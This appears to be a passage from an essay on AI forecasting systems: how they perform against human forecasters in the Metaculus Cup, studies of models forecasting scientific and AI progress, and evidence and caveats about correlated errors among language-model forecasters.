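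The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a great deal. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August machines held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. Machines finished that Cup first and second, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). The three sources of evidence have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, that on short-term questions of general interest the best machine forecasters are about as good as the best people.

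### Whether anyone has tested them on AI

All these results pool many subjects, so a system could do well overall and badly on AI progress. Much of the available evidence about forecasts of AI progress is indirect.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions and tested six models on them. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". The models did much better at choosing which of four technical approaches would work, with GPT-5.4 scoring 79%. All six predicted dates that were too late on average. GPT-5.4 missed by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by 36 months.

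Part of the lateness comes from the test, which includes only advances that had already happened. For example, a calibrated forecaster might give an advance equal chances of arriving in 2026 or 2030 and answer 2028. The test includes such advances only if they arrived in 2026, so the forecaster looks two years late. The models also answered without searching for current news, which the best forecasting systems rely on. Still, models that predict scientific advances too late would have the same fault as the human panels that expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred.

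*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Language models can correctly identify which of two existing AI systems does better on a benchmark for 77 to 80% of pairs. Knowing how strong today's systems are helps in forecasting next year's, but comparing existing systems isn't the same task as forecasting.

Human forecast aggregates have underestimated how quickly machine forecasting would improve. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, which a bot then won. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in the LEAP panel's survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Within months of the survey, the best systems had matched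 that baseline. The superforecasters came closest, but many of them expected an early win because they thought the benchmark's design favoured machines, so their forecast was partly a judgement about the benchmark.

Two machine forecasters gave Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander, who supports that goal, didn't accept the figures because machines had proved themselves only on ordinary short-term questions and AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. Alexander also admitted that it looked bad to reject the machines the first time they challenged a cherished view. Both the objection and the admission are fair. Researchers can guard against rejecting forecasts they dislike by deciding which kinds of question to trust a machine on before asking it anything.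 A treaty depends on politics, where general forecasters have the better record, so this was a poor question on which to reject the machines' forecasts.

### Errors that models share

The two systems gave similar answers on the treaty, and also on whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040 (7% and 8.8%). Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent systems would be, because they were built on language models that had learned from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

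Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

That contrast is probably too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always answer 40% therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have no sources in common. A fair comparison would apply the same measure to individual people answering the same 568 questions. The models were also old, worked without search, and were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.084.

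Other evidence also suggests that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so shared correct answers didn't count as agreement. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or were individually accurate, so better models may be less independent of each other. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten. Weak members explain some of that gap, but the larger team would have scored higher if its errors had cancelled out.

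Spiro also checked whether people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus crowd later moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than expected from its movement toward the truth. The study could easily have missed a small effect, and it compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people had much practice with chatbots. Top forecasters now routinely use AI for research, according to de Neufville. If most of a site's users ask the same two or three models for background, several hundred of the forecasts behind its median will share those models' errors.

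A researcher's own forecast can share errors with machine forecasts and market prices. Someone who builds a model of AI progress with Claude's help, consults a machine forecaster that runs on Claude, and then checks a market where similar bots trade may see three numbers agree and feel much surer than the evidence allows. Writing down a forecast before looking at the others helps, as it does with a crowd, and a machine's stated reasons may include facts the researcher can check.
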